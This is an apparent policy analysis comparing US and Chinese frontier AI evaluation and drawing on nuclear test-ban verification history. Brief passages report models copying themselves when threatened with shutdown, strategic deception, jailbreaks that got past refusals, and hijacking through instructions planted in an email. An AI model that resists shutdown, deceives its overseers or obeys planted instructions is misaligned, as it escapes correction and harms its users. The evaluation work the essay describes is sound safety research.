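Singapore's low first result on the arithmetic test was a surprise because all three laboratories had used similar methods, with eight worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to the test setup, not the model's arithmetic. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and used different software to extract the final number. Once they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose by more than six points.

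The American and British scores still differed by 1.6 points. The network did not define its margins of error, but they match one standard error for a test of this size, about 1,300 questions. Doubling them to get 95% margins gives an E of about 1.02, just enough to call for an explanation. The Americans and Singaporeans had used the same worked examples and the British apparently had not, which may account for some of the gap.

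The reading scores differed by more than nine points because the Americans had deliberately spent more time improving their instructions. Nobody had made a mistake, so the teams could not remove the difference by correcting code. They would have had to agree on how much effort a fair test allows. The United States and China would face the same question, and it would be harder to settle because they would have more at stake and less goodwill.

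The conditions were also favourable. The model used no tools, the questions were so easy for it that the network thought two of the sets were probably exhausted as tests, and experts from three friendly governments met every week. Only the American laboratory ran the model on the third set, which covered 14 languages, so there were no other results to compare with its own.

The second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, shifted the focus to languages. Singapore tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Mandarin. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Another AI model graded the answers, and people in the participating countries then checked the grades. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese to see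 whether a different computing set-up changed the results, but the main findings Vij and colleagues report are about languages and graders, not differences between laboratories' results.

Grading was a large source of disagreement. The AI grader and the human graders differed on 10.6% of the Mandarin answers and 18.9% of the Japanese ones. Human graders also disagreed with each other. When a model accidentally repeated a password it was supposed to protect, for example, the Mandarin grader counted the attack as a success and the English grader did not. Yet more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages arose because the models had given different answers, which suggests that differences in human judgement were the smaller problem.

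Translation may explain some of those different answers. In one Malay prompt, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds more innocent. An American–Chinese test in both languages would need people to check that the two versions of each task were equally difficult and sounded equally suspicious. For hacking tests, the two countries could avoid much of this problem by agreeing to use English instructions, though Chinese officials might object to a test that ignores how Chinese users would misuse a model.

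Britain led a separate hacking test in the same round, giving Mistral Large ten attempts at each of 40 Cybench tasks and at about 13,000 prompts from a French set. The members had agreed on the instructions and software in advance, which made the logs quicker to review, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025). Agreeing in advance also made the results easier to interpret together. But because only Britain ran the two tests, they did not show whether another laboratory would have obtained the same results.

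Nine members took part in the third exercise, on AI agents, and published first results in July 2025. The United States was not listed as a participant, although the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench. Singapore led the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The more reliable of two AI graders disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of results, depending on the language. Both AI graders were generally more lenient than the human graders, but they were stricter in Mandarin. A correction based on the English results could therefore make grading in Mandarin less accurate.

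Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms for the EU. They gave two open models the same starting conditions, then changed one setting at a time. Many of the changes mattered less than the testers had expected:

- Rewording the instructions had no significant effect overall.
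- Taking away one of the main tools had little effect, because the models found ways round the loss.
- Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens brought almost no extra successes.
- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt one model and barely affected the other.

This helps negotiators a little, since they might not need to negotiate every setting. But the models were weak on the harder tasks, and Seah and colleagues warn that a low token limit could hide the abilities of stronger models. Faults in the test computers may have mattered more than most settings. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Two laboratories with different faults could easily produce different scores from the same protocol.

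The network's public work in 2026 has consisted of guidance. It met in San Diego in December 2025, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* described the results in February 2026. Its July meeting in Seoul coincided with the completion of the guide. UK AISI's account of that meeting mentions no fourth joint test, though members may have run one without announcing it. The members plan to work on guidance for agents next.

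The United States and China could save time by starting from this guide, but it might not look neutral in Beijing. It builds on NIST's guidance. CAISI (2026) also said that the consensus reached in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, and it promised to keep advocating for American interests in the network. Cai Cuihong's objection to frameworks defined by the United States alone would partly apply to the guide. Chinese testers would probably want to rewrite some of it, even where they agreed with it.

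### An open model as the reference object

All three exercises used models with downloadable weights, although the fraud and data-leak tests in the third also included a private model. The United States and China could use open models too. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory would download the same file and compare digital fingerprints to confirm that their copies were identical. Each would then test the model on its own computers. Neither would have to admit the other's inspectors or reveal anything about its private models.

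A comparison should use at least one American and one Chinese model, so that neither side could suspect the other of choosing a model it had specially prepared for. The models should also differ in strength. Two laboratories that both score a strong model at 96% may still disagree badly about one that scores around 60%, because a test that is very easy for a model leaves little room for their results to differ.

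The laboratories could begin with public tasks and proceed in this order:

1. Agree on the protocol in writing, including the scoring rule and both margins of error.
2. Run the test several times at home to measure repeatability.
3. Exchange sealed scores, so that neither side can adjust its result to match the other's.
4. Compare settings and selected logs wherever the scores differ by more than the margins allow.
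5. Correct the protocol and repeat the test with new tasks.

The same model weights can behave differently in different laboratories. Laboratories often round the numbers in a large model so that it runs on fewer chips, which can worsen its performance. Different software may also format the instructions differently or cut off long inputs. NAAIMES notes that even at a temperature of zero, where the model should always choose its most likely next word, results can vary because of how a computer groups requests. Because of export restrictions, American and Chinese laboratories may also use different chips. The protocol would have to specify the rounding and the software, and a short set of trial questions could reveal a badly installed model before the real test.

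After the first comparison, a laboratory could retest the reference model whenever it changed its tools or staff. Since the model itself would be unchanged, a different score would show that the laboratory's method had drifted.

Success with an open model would show that the two laboratories can measure the same thing in the same way when both have access to the model. But the most capable American models are private, so Chinese testers would need some other reason to believe a score that CAISI reported for one of them.

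### Committees where both countries already sit

Some parts of a shared method already exist. Both countries belong to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI committee of the two main international standards organisations. The committee held its first full meeting in Beijing in 2018 and has an American secretariat. In 2022 it published a standard vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, and a specification for measuring how well a system sorts things into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. A 2023 standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI.

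These documents help with basic terms, reporting and record-keeping, but none of the three specifies hacking tasks, rules for elicitation or a score at which a model counts as dangerous. The committee has since begun a separate series on testing AI, where a common protocol would fit better.

Both countries also belong to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Its technical standards are voluntary, and much of its AI work has concerned communications networks, multimedia and health. From 2018 to 2023, the ITU and the World Health Organization ran a group that worked on common ways to assess medical AI. The group is a useful precedent for joint testing, but there is no reason to expect a system that reads X-rays to hide its abilities, and its developers generally want a high score.

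Standards committees work by consensus and often take about three years to finish a document, which is too slow for a list of hacking tasks. They also publish what they agree on, so they could not hold the part of a test that must stay secret. They are better suited to the parts of a method that change more slowly, such as definitions, how to calculate margins, and the format of test reports. American and Chinese laboratories could first try these out on an open model, then propose what worked to a standards committee.

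## How far apart American and Chinese testing is

Testers in both countries already measure severe risks, and each side tests the other's models. CAISI has published results for models from three Chinese companies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that belongs to CnAISDA, has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Both have used Cybench, the set of hacking tasks that the international network also used in its exercises. In their 2026 reports, however, they never scored the same model on the same tasks, so a comparison has to start with their methods.

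### What CAISI measures

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results. In September 2025 CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates". A Chinese negotiator would have some reason to ask whether CAISI is a neutral partner, even if its measurements are sound.

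CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, in November 2025, and three more Chinese models in 2026. The table gives its main hacking and software results, in percent. Most come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The Kimi K3 score comes from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench (attacks on browser software) | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | PortBench (rewriting programs) |
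|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Private | 57.2 | 65.6 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Private | 40.7 | 70.5 | 78.0 |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Private | 38.1 | 48.4 | 60.7 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Public | 32 | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Public | 21.4 | 39.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Public | – | 32 (estimated) | 43.8 |

ExploitBench tests a model on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and gives partial credit for each step it completes towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the most serious step, running code of its choice on the target. The strongest models reached that step on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 could therefore exceed a limit on the overall score while staying within a limit on completed attacks.

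CAISI combines its benchmarks into one rating by a method borrowed from school examinations. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, such that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) rated GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI also converts ratings into time, and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. The time estimate is useful for tracking which country is ahead, but it does not show how dangerous a model is, and it treats many different skills as a single ability.

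CAISI's own scores also vary. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July, but 24% in the joint assessment with UK AISI two weeks later, and neither document explains the change. The first score has a standard error of 0.9. If the second is about as precise, the E value from the previous section is roughly 1, the usual limit. So a gap of two or three points between an American and a Chinese score would be about the same size as the gap between CAISI's two published scores.

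### The classified tests

American testing also includes a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models, set up by an executive order of 2 June 2026. According to Asia Society, national security agencies lead the process in coordination with CAISI, and the results determine whether a system counts as a "covered frontier model". The order encourages but doesn't require developers of such models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The tests are secret because a published threshold could reveal what American agencies know about attack and defence.

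The order is only about hacking. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a separate, secret process.

This matters for the exchange that Bessent announced, because US officials are least able to share the tests that their government is likely to trust most for a decision about hacking. CAISI could offer its public methods instead, but Chinese officials would know that the Americans had kept another set back. In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while agencies put the order into effect. The July reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 suggest that the pause was short or did not cover Chinese models.

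China may be moving towards secrecy as well. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Depending on the final wording, those rules might cover some of the software a joint hacking test would need.

### What Chinese institutions measure

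The closest Chinese counterpart to CAISI's reports comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published a framework that sets red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings that call for stronger precautions. Testers decide where a model falls relative to these lines by considering its abilities together with where people will use it and who might misuse it.

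The laboratory's first test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven risk areas. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for self-replication or strategic deception.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues updated five of the seven areas with 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used Cybench to judge how much a model could help a human attacker, and a version of PACEbench they had expanded to 32 simulated environments to judge whether it could attack alone. Models solved easy and medium Cybench tasks quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own mistakes.

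That conclusion was soon out of date. In July UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the best models did so in six or seven. The newer models were stronger, and the testers allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, so it is unclear how much the two findings would differ under a common protocol.

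Leaving the dates aside, the two institutions differ most in what they choose to test:

| | CAISI, 2026 reports on Chinese models | Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 and 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Browser attacks, puzzles, a simulated company network (with UK AISI) | Cybench puzzles, 32 simulated environments |
| Biology | Whether the model answers sensitive questions, and in how much detail | Finding errors in laboratory procedures, hazardous knowledge, refusals |
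| Loss of control | No tests | Deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research |
| Persuasion | No tests | Shifts in the opinions of people and of other models |
| Form of the result | Scores and a lag in months | Green, yellow or red zone |

Agreement would clearly come most easily on hacking. The biological tests are less alike than they look, because CAISI's measures only whether a model complies, not whether its answers are correct. A model that confidently gave useless instructions would do badly on CAISI's test but look fairly harmless on a test of knowledge. CAISI's reports on Chinese models contain nothing on loss of control to compare with the Shanghai results.

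Concordia AI also runs a public monitor that tracks models' risks over time. An early edition, described in *10 key insights*, covered hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Within a year the highest risk index had risen by 31% for hacking and by 50% for loss of control. Risk scores for the GPT and Claude families stayed consistently low, although CAISI rates American models as the most capable. These results are compatible because the monitor's scores evidently reflect safeguards as well as ability, while CAISI's rating covers only ability. But an official who read only the headlines would think the testers disagreed about which country's models were more dangerous. By August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter was reporting that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

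China's official contribution is a framework from TC260, the national standards committee under the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Version 2.0 appeared in September 2025 and version 3.0 a year later. Version 2.0 covers loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that it isn't binding but may show where Chinese standards are heading. It calls for a system of safety assessment, though the Carnegie Endowment considers the science of measurement immature in China and everywhere else. Other Chinese institutions have also built tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, is a benchmark for severe risks. American officials would first have to find out which of these tests the Chinese government wanted to contribute.

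Nobody seems to count how many leading Chinese developers publish safety test results, and the known cases are mixed. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it published coding scores but none for hacking, resistance to hijacking, or safeguards. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Z.ai with sharing more than in the previous edition, and Moonshot announced in October 2026 that it had removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. American companies publish more, though the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that their safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

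China has one mandatory test. Before offering a generative AI service to the public, a developer must file it with the CAC and, if the service uses the developer's own large language model, complete a security assessment. The CAC oversees online information and public opinion, so a successful filing shows that the regulator accepts the service, including what it tells users. A CAISI report gives scores, and no company needs one to release a model. A model could have Chinese approval and still score 60% on a hacking test, so neither government could accept the other's document in place of its own.

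### The same model in both countries

GPT-5.2 comes closest to being a model that both sides tested. Liu and colleagues included it among their 13 models, and CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 had similar overall capabilities to it, but the table of scores for CAISI's report leaves GPT-5.2 out. The Kimi K2 family doesn't provide a shared model either, because the Shanghai testers examined a standard version and CAISI a reasoning version.

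Chinese developers' own scores give a better comparison. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro level with American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI's put it level with one released about eight months earlier. The six-month gap came mainly from the choice of tests. CAISI's suite included tasks that DeepSeek had not reported, some of them private, and V4 Pro did worse on several of these. CAISI had committed to the suite in advance, so it did not pick the tests for their results. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions that both had used.

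GLM-5.2 followed the same pattern. Z.ai placed it between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test PortBench. CAISI again reproduced the developer's scores on two public tests, but it had to use Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics problems because scores fell by 5 to 10% without it. CAISI also notes that its results on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, tend to be lower than other testers' because of differences in prompts, supporting software and token budgets.

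An American laboratory has repeatedly matched Chinese scores when it used the same questions and settings, which suggests that the two countries can get nearly the same results. But those were question-and-answer tests, where much less can go wrong than in a test of an agent attacking a network, and no Chinese laboratory has publicly repeated one of CAISI's hacking tests. Agreeing on which tasks to use is likely to be harder than matching scores.

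American and Chinese tests have produced similar findings on safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking questions in CAISI's tests but never refused to build an attack step by step, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from doing so either. *AI Safety in China #24* describes tests in which a state-linked Chinese think tank found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against such misuse.

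### Who can examine whose models

CAISI needed no permission to download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers. Chinese testers can usually, at most, buy access to the public versions of private American models, which have outer filters switched on. CAISI tested the hacking skills of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with those filters off. A Chinese laboratory that ran the same tasks on the public versions could get much lower scores and might underestimate the American models.

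Even paid access is uncertain. Asia Society reports that the Commerce Department used export-control law in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. It also says that when Chinese researchers argue that a proper assessment requires access, people in Washington can hear a request for American technology.

Exchanging results would therefore give the Chinese side more new information than the American side, because the Americans can already test many Chinese models themselves. Exchanging methods would be more even. American officials might want something in return for results, such as access to Chinese models before release, when the weights are still private. Some Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-max, keep their weights private after release too, so the division between open Chinese models and closed American ones is not complete.

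Being able to download a model's weights does not guarantee an adequate test. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Open weights also call for a harsher test than CAISI has published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, recommends that developers measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of a model by retraining it. CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with its trained-in safeguards in place and did not retrain it to bring out more skill. CAISI's hacking score for the model may therefore be too low by the standard Z.ai helped to write.

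Chinese developers have a reason to want better measurements of American models. Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would advance the world's frontier of hacking ability. Tse and colleagues recommend the strictest checks for an open model that exceeds the best private ones, and lighter checks for one well below them. A company can't apply either rule without knowing how good the private models are, and most of those are American.

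### Four terms

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", which usually concerns accidents and unintended harm, and "security", which concerns attackers. A Chinese proposal for tests of AI *anquan* might include data protection and political content along with hacking. CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and its reports now use the terms "capabilities", "security" and "safeguards". Both sides test for political content. CAISI counted how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that some Chinese institutions test for output that the government considers harmful to the national image. A joint protocol would be better without either kind of political test.

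The Chinese policy phrase "secure and controllable" (安全可控) does not correspond to any particular test. Applied to AI, it seems to mean that people stay in control of the technology and that it doesn't endanger the state or society. American companies may remember the phrase from the mid-2010s, when Chinese regulators demanded "secure and controllable" computer systems in banks and foreign suppliers took this as pressure on the banks to buy Chinese products. A joint statement can use the phrase, but a test protocol would have to replace it with something testers can observe.

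"Loss of control" is easier to translate, but the two sides give it different weight. The Shanghai AI Laboratory breaks it down into testable behaviours, such as a model copying itself to another machine when threatened with shutdown. CAISI's closest published test covers hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions in an email and the model obeys them, so the owner loses control to a person rather than to the model. Chinese opinion also varies. The think tank behind the coding tests ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term, whereas the Chinese regulator drew attention to it in September 2026.

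"Red line" is the term most likely to mislead. In diplomacy it means something the other side must not do, but the Shanghai framework uses it for an outcome that developers must prevent, and crossing it means suspending a release. The American order also has a threshold, but crossing it only makes a model a candidate for government review.

For open models, Tse and colleagues would set the limit by weighing the danger against society's ability to withstand it, so the same model could be acceptable in a well-defended country but not in a poorly defended one. This is sensible advice for a developer, but it fits badly with the invented clause, which needs one number for both countries. Because downloaded weights cross borders, the parties would probably have to set that number with the less well-defended country in mind.

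### Who could sign a protocol

Asia Society finds that the American and Chinese governments share a weakness it calls the expertise–authority gap. In both, the bodies that know how to test models are not the ones that can give orders.

CAISI has the US government's largest group of specialists in testing advanced models, but it isn't a regulator, and its arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI are voluntary. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The National Security Agency has technical skill and far more influence, but Asia Society doubts that an intelligence service belongs in the opening rounds of talks with China. The Treasury leads those talks but has a small staff and little background in AI.

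In China, the CAC can delay a company's service, but it is mainly concerned with online information and data. The foreign ministry represents the country in AI diplomacy and relies on outside experts for technical advice. CnAISDA does not test models itself. Several of its members do, although Singer and colleagues found the quality of their tests sometimes unclear. None of them can compel a developer to hand over a model. One member with testing experience, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner for a Commerce Department agency.

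CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could therefore write a competent protocol, but it would not bind companies in either country. Bessent and He Lifeng could sign one with more political weight, but neither man's staff could judge whether its token budget was sensible. NIST and TC260 both write standards, and the regulator backs TC260, but TC260 would need a laboratory to run the tests and NIST has no power to enforce them.

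A two-part arrangement could avoid this problem. The leaders of the talks would sign a short mandate that names one laboratory on each side and protects its staff from accusations of helping a rival. The laboratories would then write the protocol and revise it without going back to the ministers each time. Asia Society expects a similar arrangement to emerge, with diplomats and security officials supervising experts as they compare evaluations, but thinks it will take at least one to two years.

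How much the gap matters depends on what the two governments want to do. To compare scores on a public model, the laboratories need little more than permission to talk to each other. The invented clause would need someone in each country with the power to stop that country's companies, such as Z.ai or Moonshot in China, from publishing a model. In the United States, CAISI lacks that power, and the June order did not create it.

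## How seismologists prepared the nuclear test bans

American and Soviet officials faced a similar gap between expertise and authority when they tried to ban nuclear tests. Seismologists knew how to detect an underground explosion but could not commit their governments to anything. Talks on verifying a ban ran on and off from 1958 to 1996. They are probably the strongest precedent for agreeing on measurement first, although parts of the record count against doing so. They bear mainly on premise 2, that unsettled disputes over measurement can block or undo an agreement, and premise 3, that experts can reach a technical agreement early and have it last until governments need it.

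### Seven weeks in Geneva

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout from open-air tests had created public pressure for a ban. In September 1957 the United States carried out RAINIER, the first fully contained underground nuclear explosion, in Nevada. Its yield, or explosive energy, was 1.7 kilotons, equal to 1,700 tons of TNT. A contained test releases no debris for other countries to collect, so they have to detect it by the seismic waves it sends through the ground. Earthquakes send out similar waves, and about ten a day are comparable in strength to RAINIER.

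President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in April 1958 that experts from both sides study how to detect violations of a test ban. Khrushchev at first refused because he considered a ban a political question, not a scientific one. Eisenhower then called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Richards and Zavales (1996) point out in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (comprehensive test-ban treaty) that the two sides understood this phrase differently. Soviet officials thought that a treaty would follow and that the experts' meeting was a formality. The Americans wanted the experts to find out whether a treaty was feasible. Bessent's phrase "best practices" could be misunderstood in a similar way.

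The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Eight countries took part, but Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes it as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. The experts soon agreed that instruments could detect tests in the air and under water. They took longer to agree on underground tests, because only one, RAINIER, had been carried out.

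The experts relied on the direction of the ground's first movement to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards on every side, so the first movement at every distant station should be upwards. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground should first move down. The Western experts did not want to depend on stations run by the Soviet Union, because a technician could make an upward movement look like a downward one by swapping a few wires.

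The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts around the world to monitor for tests. Two American physicists calculated that the network would need about 650 posts to identify 90% of events equal in strength to a one-kiloton explosion. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of earthquakes equal in strength to a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the unidentified earthquakes, which the Soviet experts estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

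The conference recommended a network based on Penney's plan but did not settle who would decide on inspections. The Western experts wanted an inspection after every unidentified event, while the Soviet experts wanted an international commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

### New data and the "big hole"

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a treaty on 31 October 1958. That month the United States had set off eight more underground explosions in Nevada, two of which produced data good enough to check the Geneva network. American seismologists lowered their estimate of RAINIER's magnitude, the standard measure of the strength of seismic waves, from 4.25 to 4.06. This small correction meant that many more earthquakes would look like an explosion of a given yield, because the explosion made weaker waves than the experts had assumed and weak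 earthquakes are much more common than strong ones.

On 5 January 1959 the chief American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that the agreed network would reach its 90% target only for explosions of about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, told Congress that seismologists might confuse 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year with five-kiloton explosions, compared with the Geneva estimate of 20 to 100.

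Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then found that a country could cheat by testing a bomb in a cavity so large that the surrounding rock would spring back instead of breaking. He calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. An American government panel thought a factor of ten more likely, and also found that closely spaced automatic stations in earthquake zones could identify 98% of one-kiloton events. But this would have required many more monitoring stations on Soviet territory.

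Soviet delegates were outraged that a country serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. They refused to consider the new Nevada data because the seismometers weren't the type specified in Geneva. Some of their other objections were stronger. Fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded the two useful explosions had the calibration needed to measure magnitude. The Soviet experts also wanted to leave out stations between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres away, where signals are weak because a layer deep in the Earth bends seismic waves away from the surface. The Americans included those stations in their average, which lowered the magnitudes and made monitoring look harder.

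This was a dispute over a scoring rule, much like the choice between pass rates of 45% and 70%. A joint working group tried to settle it in late 1959, but each delegation attached its own conclusions to the report. The technical agreement of August 1958 had lasted less than a year and a half.

Both the optimists and the pessimists had made serious mistakes. According to Richards and Zavales, seismologists had learned by the early 1970s that they could confuse approximately zero Soviet and Chinese earthquakes a year with five-kiloton explosions, whereas Romney had estimated 100 to 500. The rule about the first movement also proved unreliable, because background vibration often hides which way the ground first moves. A better method compares the waves that travel along the Earth's surface with those that travel through its interior. When an explosion and an earthquake produce equally strong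 interior waves, the explosion's surface waves are much weaker. Researchers published good evidence for this in 1963, too late to help the negotiators.

The conference therefore supports only part of premise 3. Experts from rival countries reached a detailed agreement in seven weeks, before their governments had agreed on anything. But they had based their design for a worldwide system on data from a single underground explosion, and nobody had tested the system.

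### From twenty inspections to seven

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which its experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. It also wanted about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government accepted the magnitude limit in March on condition that both sides also temporarily stop smaller tests.

When the negotiators agreed on a limit of magnitude 4.75, neither government knew that explosions of very different yields could produce the same magnitude in different places. That magnitude later turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. A treaty with this limit would have restricted Soviet weapon designers about four times as tightly as American ones.

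In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of ordinary explosive underground in Central Asia and reported waves as strong as those from five kilotons in Nevada. Latter did not accept this because they had given no confirming details, but modern seismologists would expect the same result. The Americans learned that signal strength varied with location from their own test in December 1961, when a three-kiloton explosion in New Mexico produced stronger signals than a five-kiloton one had in Nevada. Seismologists also estimated the New Mexico explosion's depth at about 130 kilometres, but its true depth was 350 metres. Under criteria that the Soviet side had proposed, it would have counted as an earthquake.

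Other research was more encouraging. With better records, American scientists cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and expected to be unable to identify only 10 to 15 events. The number of inspections they asked for fell too:

| Date | American demand, per year | Soviet offer, per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than the earlier 12 to 20 | None |
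| End of 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

Daley uses the gap in the last row to show that verification is a political judgement. A related dispute, over sealed automatic seismic stations known as "black boxes", coincidentally ended with the same two numbers. American and Soviet scientists had suggested the stations to reduce the need for foreign staff. The Americans thought they might need as few as seven on Soviet territory, but when private talks ended on 31 January 1963, the Soviet side would accept only three.

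With 10 to 15 unidentified events a year, seven inspections would have covered about half to 70% of them, and three would have covered 20 to 30%. In either case, a government that cheated would have run a real risk of being caught. Seismologists could calculate these percentages, but they could not determine how much spying Khrushchev should tolerate or how many inspections Kennedy needed to win over two-thirds of the Senate. In July 1963 Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation to Moscow, tried to meet Soviet colleagues, but his hosts told him that all of them were away or otherwise unavailable.

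The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty that August. It did not cover underground tests, and it contained no verification provisions because each side could detect the other's tests in the air, under water and in space by its own means.

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody built the Geneva network. The nuclear powers still carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over three decades. The measurement dispute had helped block a complete ban, as premise 2 predicts, but governments did not agree to one when the dispute eased.

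### The 150-kiloton limit

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the US arms-control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon arrived in Moscow proposing 100, but the defence secretary then insisted on at least 150. Seismologists could have monitored any of these limits from abroad, but the highest interfered least with the American weapons programme.

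To estimate a yield, seismologists first measure the height and duration of a wave at many stations, correct for distance, and average the results into a magnitude, m. They then convert the magnitude into a yield, Y, in kilotons, using this relationship:

m = a + b log₁₀(Y)

The constants a and b come from past explosions of known yield, and they depend on the ground. Nevada lies in a geologically young region, where hot rock deep below the test site absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and it transmits the waves strongly. Richards and Zavales give these published values, one from 1981 and the other from 1992:

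| Test site | a | b | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | 5.68 |
| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 | 6.08 |

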